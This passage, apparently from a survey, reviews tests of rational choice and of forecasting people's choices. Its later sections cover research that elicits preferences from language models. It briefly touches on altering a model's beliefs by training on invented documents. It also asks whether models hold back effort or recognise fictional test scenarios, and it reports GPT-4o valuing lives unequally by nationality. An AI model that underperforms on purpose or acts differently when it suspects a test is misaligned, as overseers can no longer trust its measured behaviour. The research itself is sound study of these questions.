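Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extend the measure to AI procedures, for which nobody can list the possible formulas. In their artificial answers, a certainty equivalent must lie between the two prizes and must not fall when either prize or the chance of the larger one rises. With 100 such answers to learn from, CPT with three parameters scored 0.123. This differs from 0.28 partly because the score depends on how the analyst generates the patterns. Fixing $\delta$ at 1 raised the score to 0.584 but hardly changed completeness on the Zurich lotteries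 that involved only gains. This two-parameter version rules out far more behaviour and predicts the students about as well, so its success is better evidence that it describes how they choose.

They also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write a program that predicts certainty equivalents. In one version of the task it could not run any code, and in the other it could run code for up to 20 rounds before writing the program. Completeness was 0.988 without running code and 0.989 with it, but restrictiveness fell from 0.328 to 0.025, which means that the language model could fit almost any sensible pattern when it could run code. On the artificial data, 92% of its programs used a rank-dependent formula when it could not run code, but only 10% did when it could. On the students' answers, all of its programs used a rank-dependent formula in both versions.

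That choice does not show that the language model discovered the theory from the data, because the Zurich data are public and the model may have seen them in training. The score of 0.328 reflects poor fitting as well as theoretical restrictions. Without running code, the model often wrote programs that used only some of the 100 answers.

### Predicting a different group of people

The completeness scores come from held-out answers to lotteries that the forecaster had already seen other people value. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested forecasts in new domains. It used certainty equivalents for two-outcome lotteries from 44 subject pools in 14 papers. One paper, a study of risk preferences across countries, supplied 30 pools. The pools ranged from 72 to 8,906 answers, and different papers generally used different lotteries.

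Andrews and colleagues compared expected utility and CPT with two machine learning methods, random forests and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above 20, and predicts people's average answer in each group. Kernel regression gives more weight to answers about similar lotteries.

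When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested each method within the same pool, both machine learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, though not by much. They then fitted each method to one pool and used it to predict another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools. Some pools are harder to predict than others because their members disagree more, so they normalised the error:

$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{\text{error in the new pool after fitting to another pool}}{\text{lowest error of any method fitted to the new pool itself}}.$$

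A value of 2 means the forecast's error was twice that of the closest fit to the new pool. They also calculated a second ratio, which compares each method's transfer error with its error after they refitted it to the new pool.

| Method | Average error within a pool, relative to the random forest | Normalised transfer error, 5th to 95th percentile | Transfer error relative to refitting, 5th to 95th percentile |
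|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| CPT | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The methods perform similarly in the easiest cases but very differently in the hardest. The random forest predicted better than CPT in about 35% of the pairs, but rarely by much. In the worst pair, the random forest's error was almost 33 times CPT's. If a new pool is like a random draw from the same population of pools, its normalised error has at least an 81% chance of falling within the range in the table.

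CPT violates independence, so its advantage is not evidence for fully rational preferences. Expected utility, which satisfies independence, fitted worse within pools, but its 95th-percentile error was the lowest of any method. Dropping independence thus improved forecasts for familiar lotteries and people but did not protect against the largest errors elsewhere. Unlike the random forest, both theories use a single formula to connect a person's answers about different lotteries.

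### Extrapolating to new lotteries

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the random forest transfers badly because it memorises the quirks of one group of people. They used the 30 pools from the cross-country study. In 29 of them people valued the same 27 lotteries, and in the other they valued 23 of those lotteries. The ranges of transfer error were now indistinguishable across the methods, although small differences remained in the two ratios. The theories have almost no advantage when only the people change, so their advantage comes from extrapolating to new lotteries.

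An example from Andrews and colleagues shows why. Suppose one group values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. An expected utility formula and a decision tree can both fit this answer exactly. If a second group values the same lottery at 4, both methods predict 3 and miss by 1. Suppose a third group faces a lottery that pays 20 with a 10% chance and 10 otherwise, and values it at 11. The tree was fitted to only one answer, so it still predicts 3, even though the lottery pays at least 10. The expected utility formula predicts just under 11.

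The random forest did worst when its training lotteries varied little. In three of the pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. After training on one of these pools, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times CPT's, compared with 1.4 times after training on one of the other pools. Training on three pools at once narrowed the forest's range of errors considerably, so more varied data can make up for some missing theory. Andrews and colleagues mostly used the forest's default settings, and it might have transferred better with settings chosen for that purpose.

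Theories can also fit choices well but mispredict how people respond to prices. Fudenberg and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers choosing among 24 products, fitted several models to the products' market shares, and checked what the models implied about price changes. The simplest model, multinomial logit, assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the simulated shoppers need not satisfy. Mixed logit relaxes that assumption by letting tastes vary between shoppers. The table gives errors as a fraction of a baseline's error, after training on 100 markets.

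| Method | Market shares | Effect of one product's price on another's share |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 0.183 | 0.267 |
| Mixed logit | 0.140 | 0.416 |
| Language model that can run code | 0.026 | 0.106 |

Mixed logit fitted the shares better but predicted the effects of rival products' prices worse. The language model did best on both, but the setting favoured flexible models. The training data had no noise, and the test markets came from the same distribution as the training markets, so the language model did not have to extrapolate.

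### Training on consistent shoppers

A forecaster can combine a theory with a flexible method. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, used GARP to produce training data for a flexible model. They started from Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts many kinds of time series without special training. It was trained on data with trends and seasons, but not specifically to relate the price of one good to purchases of another.

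To teach it about demand, Aguiar and Kashaev created 50,000 artificial shoppers, each with 50 budgets and three goods. For each budget, their program divided the money at random, as in Bronars's test, but kept the result only if the shopper's whole history still satisfied GARP. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function rationalises any such history, so the program could cover a wide variety of preferences without specifying a formula for any of them. They then used 40,000 of these shoppers to adjust a set of added parameters, about 1 to 2% of the total.

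They tested the model on a portfolio experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP over all 50 choices, and the average CCEI was 0.870. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and the prices of the later budgets, and it predicted up to 15 further choices. Bundle error is the average straight-line distance between the predicted and chosen bundles.

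| Choices predicted | Random bundles on the budget | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 after GARP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 |
| Next 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 |
| Next 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 |
| Next 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 |

Training cut the error by 31% for the next choice and by 17 to 18% over the longer horizons. The reduction was larger for the next choice because the original model did unusually badly on it. The trained model's error was about 14 at every horizon.

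These results suggest that rationality can be useful as a prior, or starting assumption, even when it is false for most people. Varian's method gives an empty forecast set for anyone whose past choices violate GARP. For the trained model, consistency is only a common pattern in its training data, so it can still make a forecast for that person. Over ten choices, its forecasts were more accurate than the original model's for 121 of the 154 people.

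They were less accurate for 33 people, and the CCEI poorly predicts which people these will be. Its correlation with the trained model's accuracy over ten choices was 0.456, but this measures accuracy rather than improvement, and consistent people may be easier to predict with any method. Aguiar and Kashaev also cite Nitsch and colleagues' finding that the CCEI depends heavily on how it is measured, so it may be an unreliable measure of the person. Aguiar and Kashaev recommend using the trained model for everyone.

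### What the artificial shoppers taught

Consistency is not the only difference between the artificial shoppers' data and ordinary time series. The shoppers always spend exactly 100, their prices vary widely, and their purchases have no trends or seasons. Chronos-2 could have learned these features from shoppers who keep to their budgets but violate GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model only with the original model and with random bundles, so their results do not show how much rationality contributed.

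Bronars's random shoppers have no preferences, but a model trained on their choices would still learn that people buy less of a good when its price rises. The shoppers spend an average of a third of their money on each of three goods, so when a good's price doubles, they buy half as much of it on average.

A model trained on random shoppers would not learn to use one person's past choices to predict the next, because those choices are unrelated. GARP makes them related, since each accepted purchase limits the later ones. The missing experiment would repeat the training with the same prices and budgets but without the GARP check. If the error still fell to about 14, the budget constraint and the other shared features would account for the improvement. If it fell much less, consistency would account for most of the improvement. A fairer version might also give the inconsistent shoppers stable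 habits, such as spending half their money on one good whenever its price is in a certain range, so that their past choices were informative too.

### Ten thousand choice problems

The case for flexible methods is stronger when data are plentiful. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues published choices from 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They built neural networks that were constrained by a theory's assumptions but learned its functions from the data, then relaxed the assumptions in stages. The table shows how often each network predicted which gamble most people chose in problems it had not been trained on.

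| Network | What it can learn | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | A utility function and probability weights | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent | Any smooth function of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions, two sets of weights and when to use each | 84.15% |

The context-dependent network can value a gamble differently depending on the other gamble on offer, so its predictions can violate both independence and transitivity. This flexibility improved accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over expected utility, but only with a large amount of data. Theories designed by people predicted better than the neural networks when the data included only as many problems as earlier experiments had used. The mixture of theories was nearly as accurate as the context-dependent network and needed less data,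 because it only had to learn when to apply a few familiar functions.

The improvement does not prove that individuals have cyclic preferences. The networks predicted the share of participants who chose each gamble, and majorities can form cycles even when every participant has a consistent ranking, as with the three selves in the earlier example. Peterson and colleagues found similar results when they evaluated the models on individual participants, but a network that is allowed to violate transitivity may have improved for other reasons.

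The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the network rarely had to extrapolate. This helps to reconcile the result with the findings of Andrews and colleagues, because a training set of about 9,000 varied problems will usually include something similar to a new problem, while the few lotteries used to train a random forest often will not.

Held-out choices can also reflect the peculiarities of the participants who made them. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared several models and datasets and found evidence of bias in the data Peterson and colleagues collected online. When one gamble was clearly better than the other, participants' choices were consistently skewed towards an even split. Thomas and colleagues hypothesised that these participants made noisier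 decisions, and modelled the noise explicitly.

Peterson and colleagues had found that such pairs were among those where the context-dependent network differed most from the classic theories. Their mixture model treats these pairs separately, using a fixed probability that people choose the better gamble. Some of the flexible models' advantage may therefore come from predicting how often these participants made mistakes. That improves forecasts of held-out choices from the same experiment, but it could worsen forecasts for people who read the gambles more carefully.

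## From 2023: Choices elicited from language models

The programs in the last section predicted people's choices. In 2023, researchers began to offer the same kinds of choices to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to ask whether the answers reveal preferences. Language models are convenient subjects because an experimenter can ask one model thousands of questions and start each afresh, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. But the answers also depend on details that should not matter, such as which option comes first.

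### Asking for a choice

A typical question describes two options, labels them A and B, and tells the model to reply with one letter. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world and asked which one the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, and in most experiments asked ten times in each order. If a model picks option x nine times out of ten when x comes first and five times out of ten when x comes second, the estimated probability that it chooses x is 70%.

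The answers vary because a language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score $u_i$, called a logit, for every token it knows, and draws token $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the draw is. When it is near zero, the model almost always gives the answer with the highest score. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this sampling rule is the multinomial logit formula. Economists who study people have to infer the scores from choices. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can inspect its internal workings, researchers can read the scores for "A" and "B" after asking once, while for closed models they have to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

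With scores, researchers can also separate a preference from the pull of a label or position. Suppose the score for "A" is 2 higher than the score for "B" when A is option x, and 1 higher when A is option y. The model will usually answer "A" in both cases. Half the difference between the two gaps, 0.5, measures the preference for x, and half their sum, 1.5, measures the pull towards "A". With that preference and no pull, the model would choose x 62% of the time.

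### From answers to utilities

To turn many such answers into one list of utilities, researchers often use a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in the 1920s. In a Thurstonian model, the utility of an option x varies from one choice to the next around a mean $\mu_x$, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the draws are independent and $\sigma$ is the same for every option, then

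$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two independent draws varies more than either draw does.

If $\sigma = 1$ and a language model chooses a over b 76% of the time and b over c 76% of the time, the means in each pair differ by 1. The means of a and c therefore differ by 2, and the formula predicts that the model will choose a over c 92% of the time. Transitivity alone would predict only that the model prefers a to c.

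Mazeika and colleagues gave each option its own $\sigma$, which replaces $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ with $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$. In both versions, x beats y more than half the time exactly when $\mu_x > \mu_y$. The fitted majorities are therefore always transitive, so neither version can reproduce a majority cycle.

### GPT-3.5 as a shopper

In the first study of this kind, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, a budget of 100 points to divide between two goods at each of 25 sets of prices. The task had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the decision maker and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

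GPT-3.5's average CCEI was at least 0.997 in all four versions, while the human averages ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. The test was demanding by Bronars's standard, because 99.9% of simulated random shoppers violated GARP. But with only two goods, any cycle in the data had to include a direct reversal between two choices, though adding many more goods would have made the test easier to pass by chance.

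The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted suggest another reservation. In all four versions, choices can be ranked by

$$\alpha x^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) y^{\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the first good and a lower $\rho$ means a stronger taste for balance. For GPT-3.5, $\alpha$ was between 0.50 and 0.51 every time and $\rho$ was between 0.47 and 0.52. For people, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and $\rho$ from 0.33 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 thus divided its points between meat and tomatoes almost exactly as it divided them between itself and a stranger. With both numbers at 0.5, a shopper spends a third of the points on a good that costs twice as much as the other, whatever the goods are.

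The model may have just applied one rule to the exchange rates. Such a rule satisfies GARP and predicts choices on new budgets well, but it may fail when the presentation changes, like the rule fitted to alphabetical piles of files. Chen and colleagues restated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left every budget the same. They also replaced the free division of points with a menu of 11 options from the budget line.

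| Goods | CCEI, original wording | CCEI, prices restated | CCEI, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People also became less consistent, but the change was smaller. After the restatement, GPT-3.5 hardly responded to prices in the first two versions, and when sharing with a stranger, it tended to buy more of whichever payoff had become more expensive. Chen and colleagues considered the choices too inconsistent to fit a utility function to them.

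They found no such effect when they told GPT-3.5 to act as, for example, a young child or someone with a college education. But Wen found in 2025 that assigning a model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP, as the economist Isaiah Andrews reports in *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, rather than divide a budget between two goods. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and included political events and new rights for AIs. They tested 18 open and 5 closed models. Asking about every pair would have required many queries, so they began with a random selection, fitted the Thurstonian model, and then asked mainly about pairs whose fitted utilities were close or whose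 outcomes had rarely appeared.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an accuracy that rose steadily with the model's capability, as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models also gave more decisive answers and had fewer cycles in their preferences. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for an agent that chooses at random.

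That is strong evidence against random answering, but some sets of options are easier to rank consistently than others. Most agents could easily rank a kayak, half a million dollars and an asteroid impact. The human experiments on intransitivity used lotteries that differed by small, offsetting amounts, so the majority cycles in 15 to 21% of their loops do not show that people are less consistent than language models.

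Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models' choices were consistent with expected utility. They used each model's choices to estimate the utility of lotteries, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. This was also true for events with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should be an average of the utilities of the possible candidates winning.

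This result is more informative than another count of cycles. The Thurstonian model estimates the distance between two utilities from how often the agent chooses one option over the other, while under expected utility theory that distance can be estimated from choices between gambles. The two methods could easily disagree, so their closer agreement in larger models suggests that the fitted utilities capture more than a ranking. However, they agree only on average. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the expected utility axioms, though fewer in models that reasoned at greater length before answering.

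### What a forced choice conceals

A model told to answer "A" or "B" cannot say that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer that they liked two options equally or that it depends. When asked directly about their preferences, individual models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Some models answered "it depends" most of the time. *Mind the Gap* concludes that forced choices often impose a preference where the model may have none.

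Mazeika and colleagues had already partly answered this. They noticed that a model without a clear preference often gives the same letter in both orders, and argued that this is how it expresses indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" whether \$3,000 came before or after a car, but consistently chose the money at \$10,000 and the car at \$1,000. When they averaged over both orders, "always A" counted as a 50% chance of choosing each option, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better.

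The improved accuracy shows only that averaging removes a disturbance, whatever it means. The car example is better evidence, but it does not distinguish indifference from the lack of any ranking. An agent that is exactly indifferent between the car and \$3,000 should take \$3,100 over the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at \$3,100, \$3,500 and \$4,000, it would be better described as having no settled ranking within that range. The answer "It depends" may have another cause, such as training to avoid taking sides on moral questions.

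A forecast can fail because the new situation may not force a choice. Even if a table of utilities perfectly predicts which letter a model will give when it must choose, it can be wrong about what the model will do when it is free to decline.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typos, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long records of software work. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But because the outcomes differ so much, the correlation mostly reflects the large gaps between them, and it can stay high even if many outcomes with similar utilities change order.

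### Portfolios, labels and extra options

In 2026, Buchanan and Foster examined close comparisons more directly by asking 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation as a measure of risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, every model always favoured it. Their other tests gave more mixed results.

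| Model | Even treatment of two identical portfolios | Transitivity | Stable odds after adding a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

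A score of 1 is perfect in every column. In the first column, a model scores 0.836 if it chooses one letter 58% of the time when the two portfolios are identical, and 0 if it always chooses the same letter. The transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that preferred a to b and b to c also preferred a to c, and random answers would score 0.5 on it.

The last column tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. A score of 0.920 means the odds changed by about 17%, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. If the odds rise from 100:1 to 1,500:1, the model will almost certainly make the same choice, but if they start at 2:1 and fall by the same factor, its preference reverses.

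Position also matters mainly when the choice is close. Buchanan and Foster counted how often each of the seven open-weight models gave the same letter in both orders, which meant that position decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42% of those designed to leave the model indifferent. The pattern fits Mazeika and colleagues' explanation of order effects, and it means a forecaster can trust the fitted preferences when one option is clearly better but not when the choice is close.

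Averaging over both orders would probably not remove the effect of the third option. Buchanan and Foster write that models with severe position bias also had the largest shifts in odds, but the correlation between the two scores across their 12 models is only about 0.24. For example, Gemma 2 treated identical portfolios fairly evenly, but its odds shifted almost as much as GPT-4o's.

Rewording the question also changed the preferences. Buchanan and Foster scored a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, both in per cent, by

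$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + s^2),$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse. For Gemma 4, $\beta$ stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. For Ministral 3, it was 0.0114 when the question used full sentences and 0.0043 when it listed the same figures compactly. Consider a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 20% and a 16% return with a standard deviation of 40%. The function fitted to the full sentences gives Ministral 3 a 65% chance of taking the safer portfolio, and the one fitted to the compact list gives it a 39% chance.

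In the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested with reasoning before answering, position bias became stronger, and in one of them the bias switched from the first option to the second. The fitted $\beta$ fell in two models and rose in the other two. Preferences inferred from immediate answers may therefore poorly predict what the same model chooses after reasoning.

### Training models to be consistent

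If inconsistency makes a model harder to predict, developers could try to train the model to choose more consistently. Andrews proposes doing this with theorems such as Afriat's. A developer would generate random budgets, ask the model to divide its money, compute the CCEI of its choices, and penalise it by 1 minus the CCEI. The penalty is zero when some utility function fits all the choices. The developer doesn't need correct answers or human judges, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's choices are consistent with one another.

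Andrews describes similar penalties for portfolio choices, based on Echenique and Saito's axiom, and for stated probabilities. A model that gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance is vulnerable to a set of bets that loses it money whether or not it rains. The penalty is the sure loss when the total stake is 1, which here is 0.05.

The CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if a bundle costs exactly as much as the one the agent bought. Andrews proves that this has zero probability when prices are random in a suitable way and the model spends its whole budget. Andrews stresses a more basic limitation, that consistency does not determine what the model pursues. A model that always splits its money evenly and one that always buys the cheapest good would both avoid the penalty. After training with this penalty, a forecaster could expect a nonempty forecast set but would still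 need to observe choices to learn which utility function the model follows. Andrews also suggests fixing a role within each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers in different roles should agree. Consistency within each role would not let a forecaster use choices in one role to predict choices in another.

Buchanan and Foster instead trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a utility function they had chosen. They set $\beta$ to 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another, then estimated it at 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively, from menus not used in training. Both versions treated identical portfolios almost evenly. The first became less sensitive to a worse third option, while the second became more sensitive, with its score falling from 0.920 to 0.800.

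Training for other purposes can make a model's choices harder to predict. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied a technique that changes what a model believes by training it on invented documents. They fitted a Thurstonian model to its choices among 500 unrelated items before and after the training. The average fitted probability of choosing the preferred item in a pair fell from about 83% to 67% in Qwen3-14B and from about 92% to 71% in Llama-3.3-70B. Even a forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly could not predict single answers with higher average accuracy. The drop was smaller when they trained an earlier version of the model and transferred the changes to the finished one. Utilities fitted to one version of a model may therefore need refitting after further training, even training unrelated to the items.

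### What held-out pairs test

Researchers usually support a fitted table by reporting its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is high. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), for example, reports an average of 94.4% across seven models. How impressive that accuracy is depends on what the forecaster already knew about the items in those pairs.

Nutter and colleagues used 12,500 comparisons among their 500 items, about 10% of the 124,750 possible pairs. Predicting the other 90% is easier than it may seem because each item appeared in 50 comparisons on average. If the answers were perfectly consistent, binary insertion could rank all 500 items with at most 3,989 comparisons. Success on held-out pairs is therefore good evidence that a single ranking describes the choices, but the forecaster is only predicting choices between items whose places in the ranking are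 already known.

The average also includes many easy pairs. Suppose a forecaster has sorted the 500 items into ten groups of 50, from best to worst, but doesn't know the order within each group. If the agent follows its ranking, the forecaster will be right about every pair from different groups and half of the pairs from the same group. That gives 95% accuracy on randomly drawn pairs, even though the forecaster can't predict the closest ones. Reporting accuracy separately for close pairs would reveal this.

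Mazeika and colleagues' attempt to change a model's preferences raises a similar question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They drew all 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes and trained the model on 80% of the questions, so an outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. They describe the result as generalisation to new scenarios, but the held-out questions were new combinations of outcomes that the model had nearly always seen in training.

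### New items, menus and formats

A table of 500 utilities contains no information about item 501, which could go anywhere in the ranking, like option d in the first section. If the model answers consistently, the experimenter could find the item's place with nine well-chosen comparisons, but that would measure the preference rather than predict it.

To predict a choice that involves a new item, the forecaster needs a rule that assigns a utility to an item from its description. A proper test would set aside some items, say 50 of the 500, and remove every comparison that involves them before fitting the rule. The forecaster would then predict the choices in the 22,500 pairs that combine a new item with a familiar one and the 1,225 pairs in which both are new. The rule should also beat the simple method of using another language model's utilities for the new items. Mazeika and colleagues found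 that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, so this method might do well.

Some existing methods could supply such a rule. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processes the description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted table. A probe can assign a utility to any text, so it could be tested on new items. They report the probes' accuracy on test data but don't state whether the outcomes in that data were new to the probes.

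They also fitted curves to quantities. For $N$ units of some good, they used

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b,$$

which gives a utility to quantities that nobody asked about. From such curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This is itself a forecast about a choice, and it is sensitive to how steep the curves are. If $a$ is 0.2 for both countries and $b$ is 0.46 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is ten to one. Yet with $\sigma = 1$, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a weak preference combined with little sensitivity to numbers.

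*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a design that could test such curves. It arranges statements in ladders of seven tiers and compares each tier with 30 statements from outside the ladder. A model may rank the tiers perfectly against one another, as it might rank seven sums of money, and still choose a lower tier over the outside statements more often than it chooses a higher one. A curve through the ladder would then mislead a forecaster about where an eighth tier belongs.

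The lottery tests come closer to a forecast for new items, since expected utility theory gives each lottery a utility based only on its prizes. The same approach works for portfolios, because a formula in return and risk applies to any portfolio. Buchanan and Foster tested this for the two trained models on held-out menus, although the returns and risks on those menus were within the training range.

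New menus and new formats need separate tests. Utilities fitted to pairs predict choices from three options only if adding the third option doesn't change the preference between the first two, and in Buchanan and Foster's experiment it often did. To test a new format, the forecaster can elicit the same preference in two ways. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) does this with language models that estimate a user's preferences in dollars. If a model values one offer at \$30 and another at \$20, it should also answer that a \$10 price change would make the user indifferent between them. The models' answers were not consistent in this way. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares formats that differ more, using preferences elicited with ten established choice tasks and preferences inferred from how models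 play strategic games.

Mazeika and colleagues also dropped the options and let the model answer in its own words. For example, they asked which painting from a Boston museum it would save from a fire. The largest models named the item with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, far more often than if they had picked at random.

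## 2026: From elicited choices to other behaviour

In 2026, several groups tested whether preferences fitted to language models' explicit choices also predict how the models do tasks such as writing reports, translating letters and fixing code. Most of the work people give these models is like this, and nobody asks them to choose or rank anything. Asking a model which painting it would save from a fire is different because, even without a list of options, the question explicitly calls for a choice.

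### Prizes for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman ran the most direct test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They reasoned that if a model's fitted utilities motivate it the way a person's wishes motivate them, the model should write better when good writing would bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

They first fitted utilities for seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of a given religion, saving people of a given nationality, saving animals of a given species, and adopting a given policy. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and with at least 88.9% accuracy for every model and kind of outcome.

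The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on the causes of technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's text won. For example, a winning essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes might save 60 giant pandas. Zhou and Ackerman compared pairs of texts whose prompts differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models picked the better text in each pair. The judges didn't know the outcomes and saw each pair in both orders.

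The panel made 8,400 comparisons and declared a tie in more than half. In the rest, the text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Decided comparisons won by the first | 95% interval |
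|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| High-ranked outcome | Children's hospital project | 48.6% | 45.7% to 51.4% |
| Hospital project and an appeal for effort | Hospital project only | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, but a forecaster using the utilities would have picked the better text barely more often than by tossing a coin. The interval is consistent with a small effect. Even at its upper end, though, because of the ties, the higher-ranked outcome would win only about 3 more comparisons per 100 than it lost.

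### Why the prizes may have failed

An agent that maximises expected utility makes an extra effort for a prize only if

$$\Delta p \,(u_{\text{prize}} - u_{\text{otherwise}}) > c,$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much it thinks the effort raises the chance of getting the prize and $c$ is the cost of the effort. The agent may not care about the prize, so that the difference in utility is zero. It may also doubt that the sponsor exists, or already be writing as well as it can, and in either case $\Delta p$ is zero.

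Zhou and Ackerman checked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. An appeal for effort didn't raise scores on standard science, maths and coding tests, so those tests could not be used to measure motivation. The appeal did raise scores on the four writing tasks, easily beating the hospital prompt, but offering high-ranked outcomes produced no better texts than that prompt. The models could therefore write better texts, and the judges could recognise them. It is less clear that the models had been holding back. The appeal led them to write essays that were about 17 words longer and used rarer words, and the judges tended to favour both. A model may treat the appeal as an instruction to change its style, whereas an offer to save pandas contains no instruction.

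It is harder to rule out that the models disbelieved the scenario. In a comment on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the study, a reader objected that a model can probably tell the scenario is fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes, such as research into bioweapons, changed the quality of the writing in the same competition format, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point shows that the models took account of the outcome, but not that they believed it was real. Developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons, and that training could affect a model's writing even when the model thinks the request is fictional.

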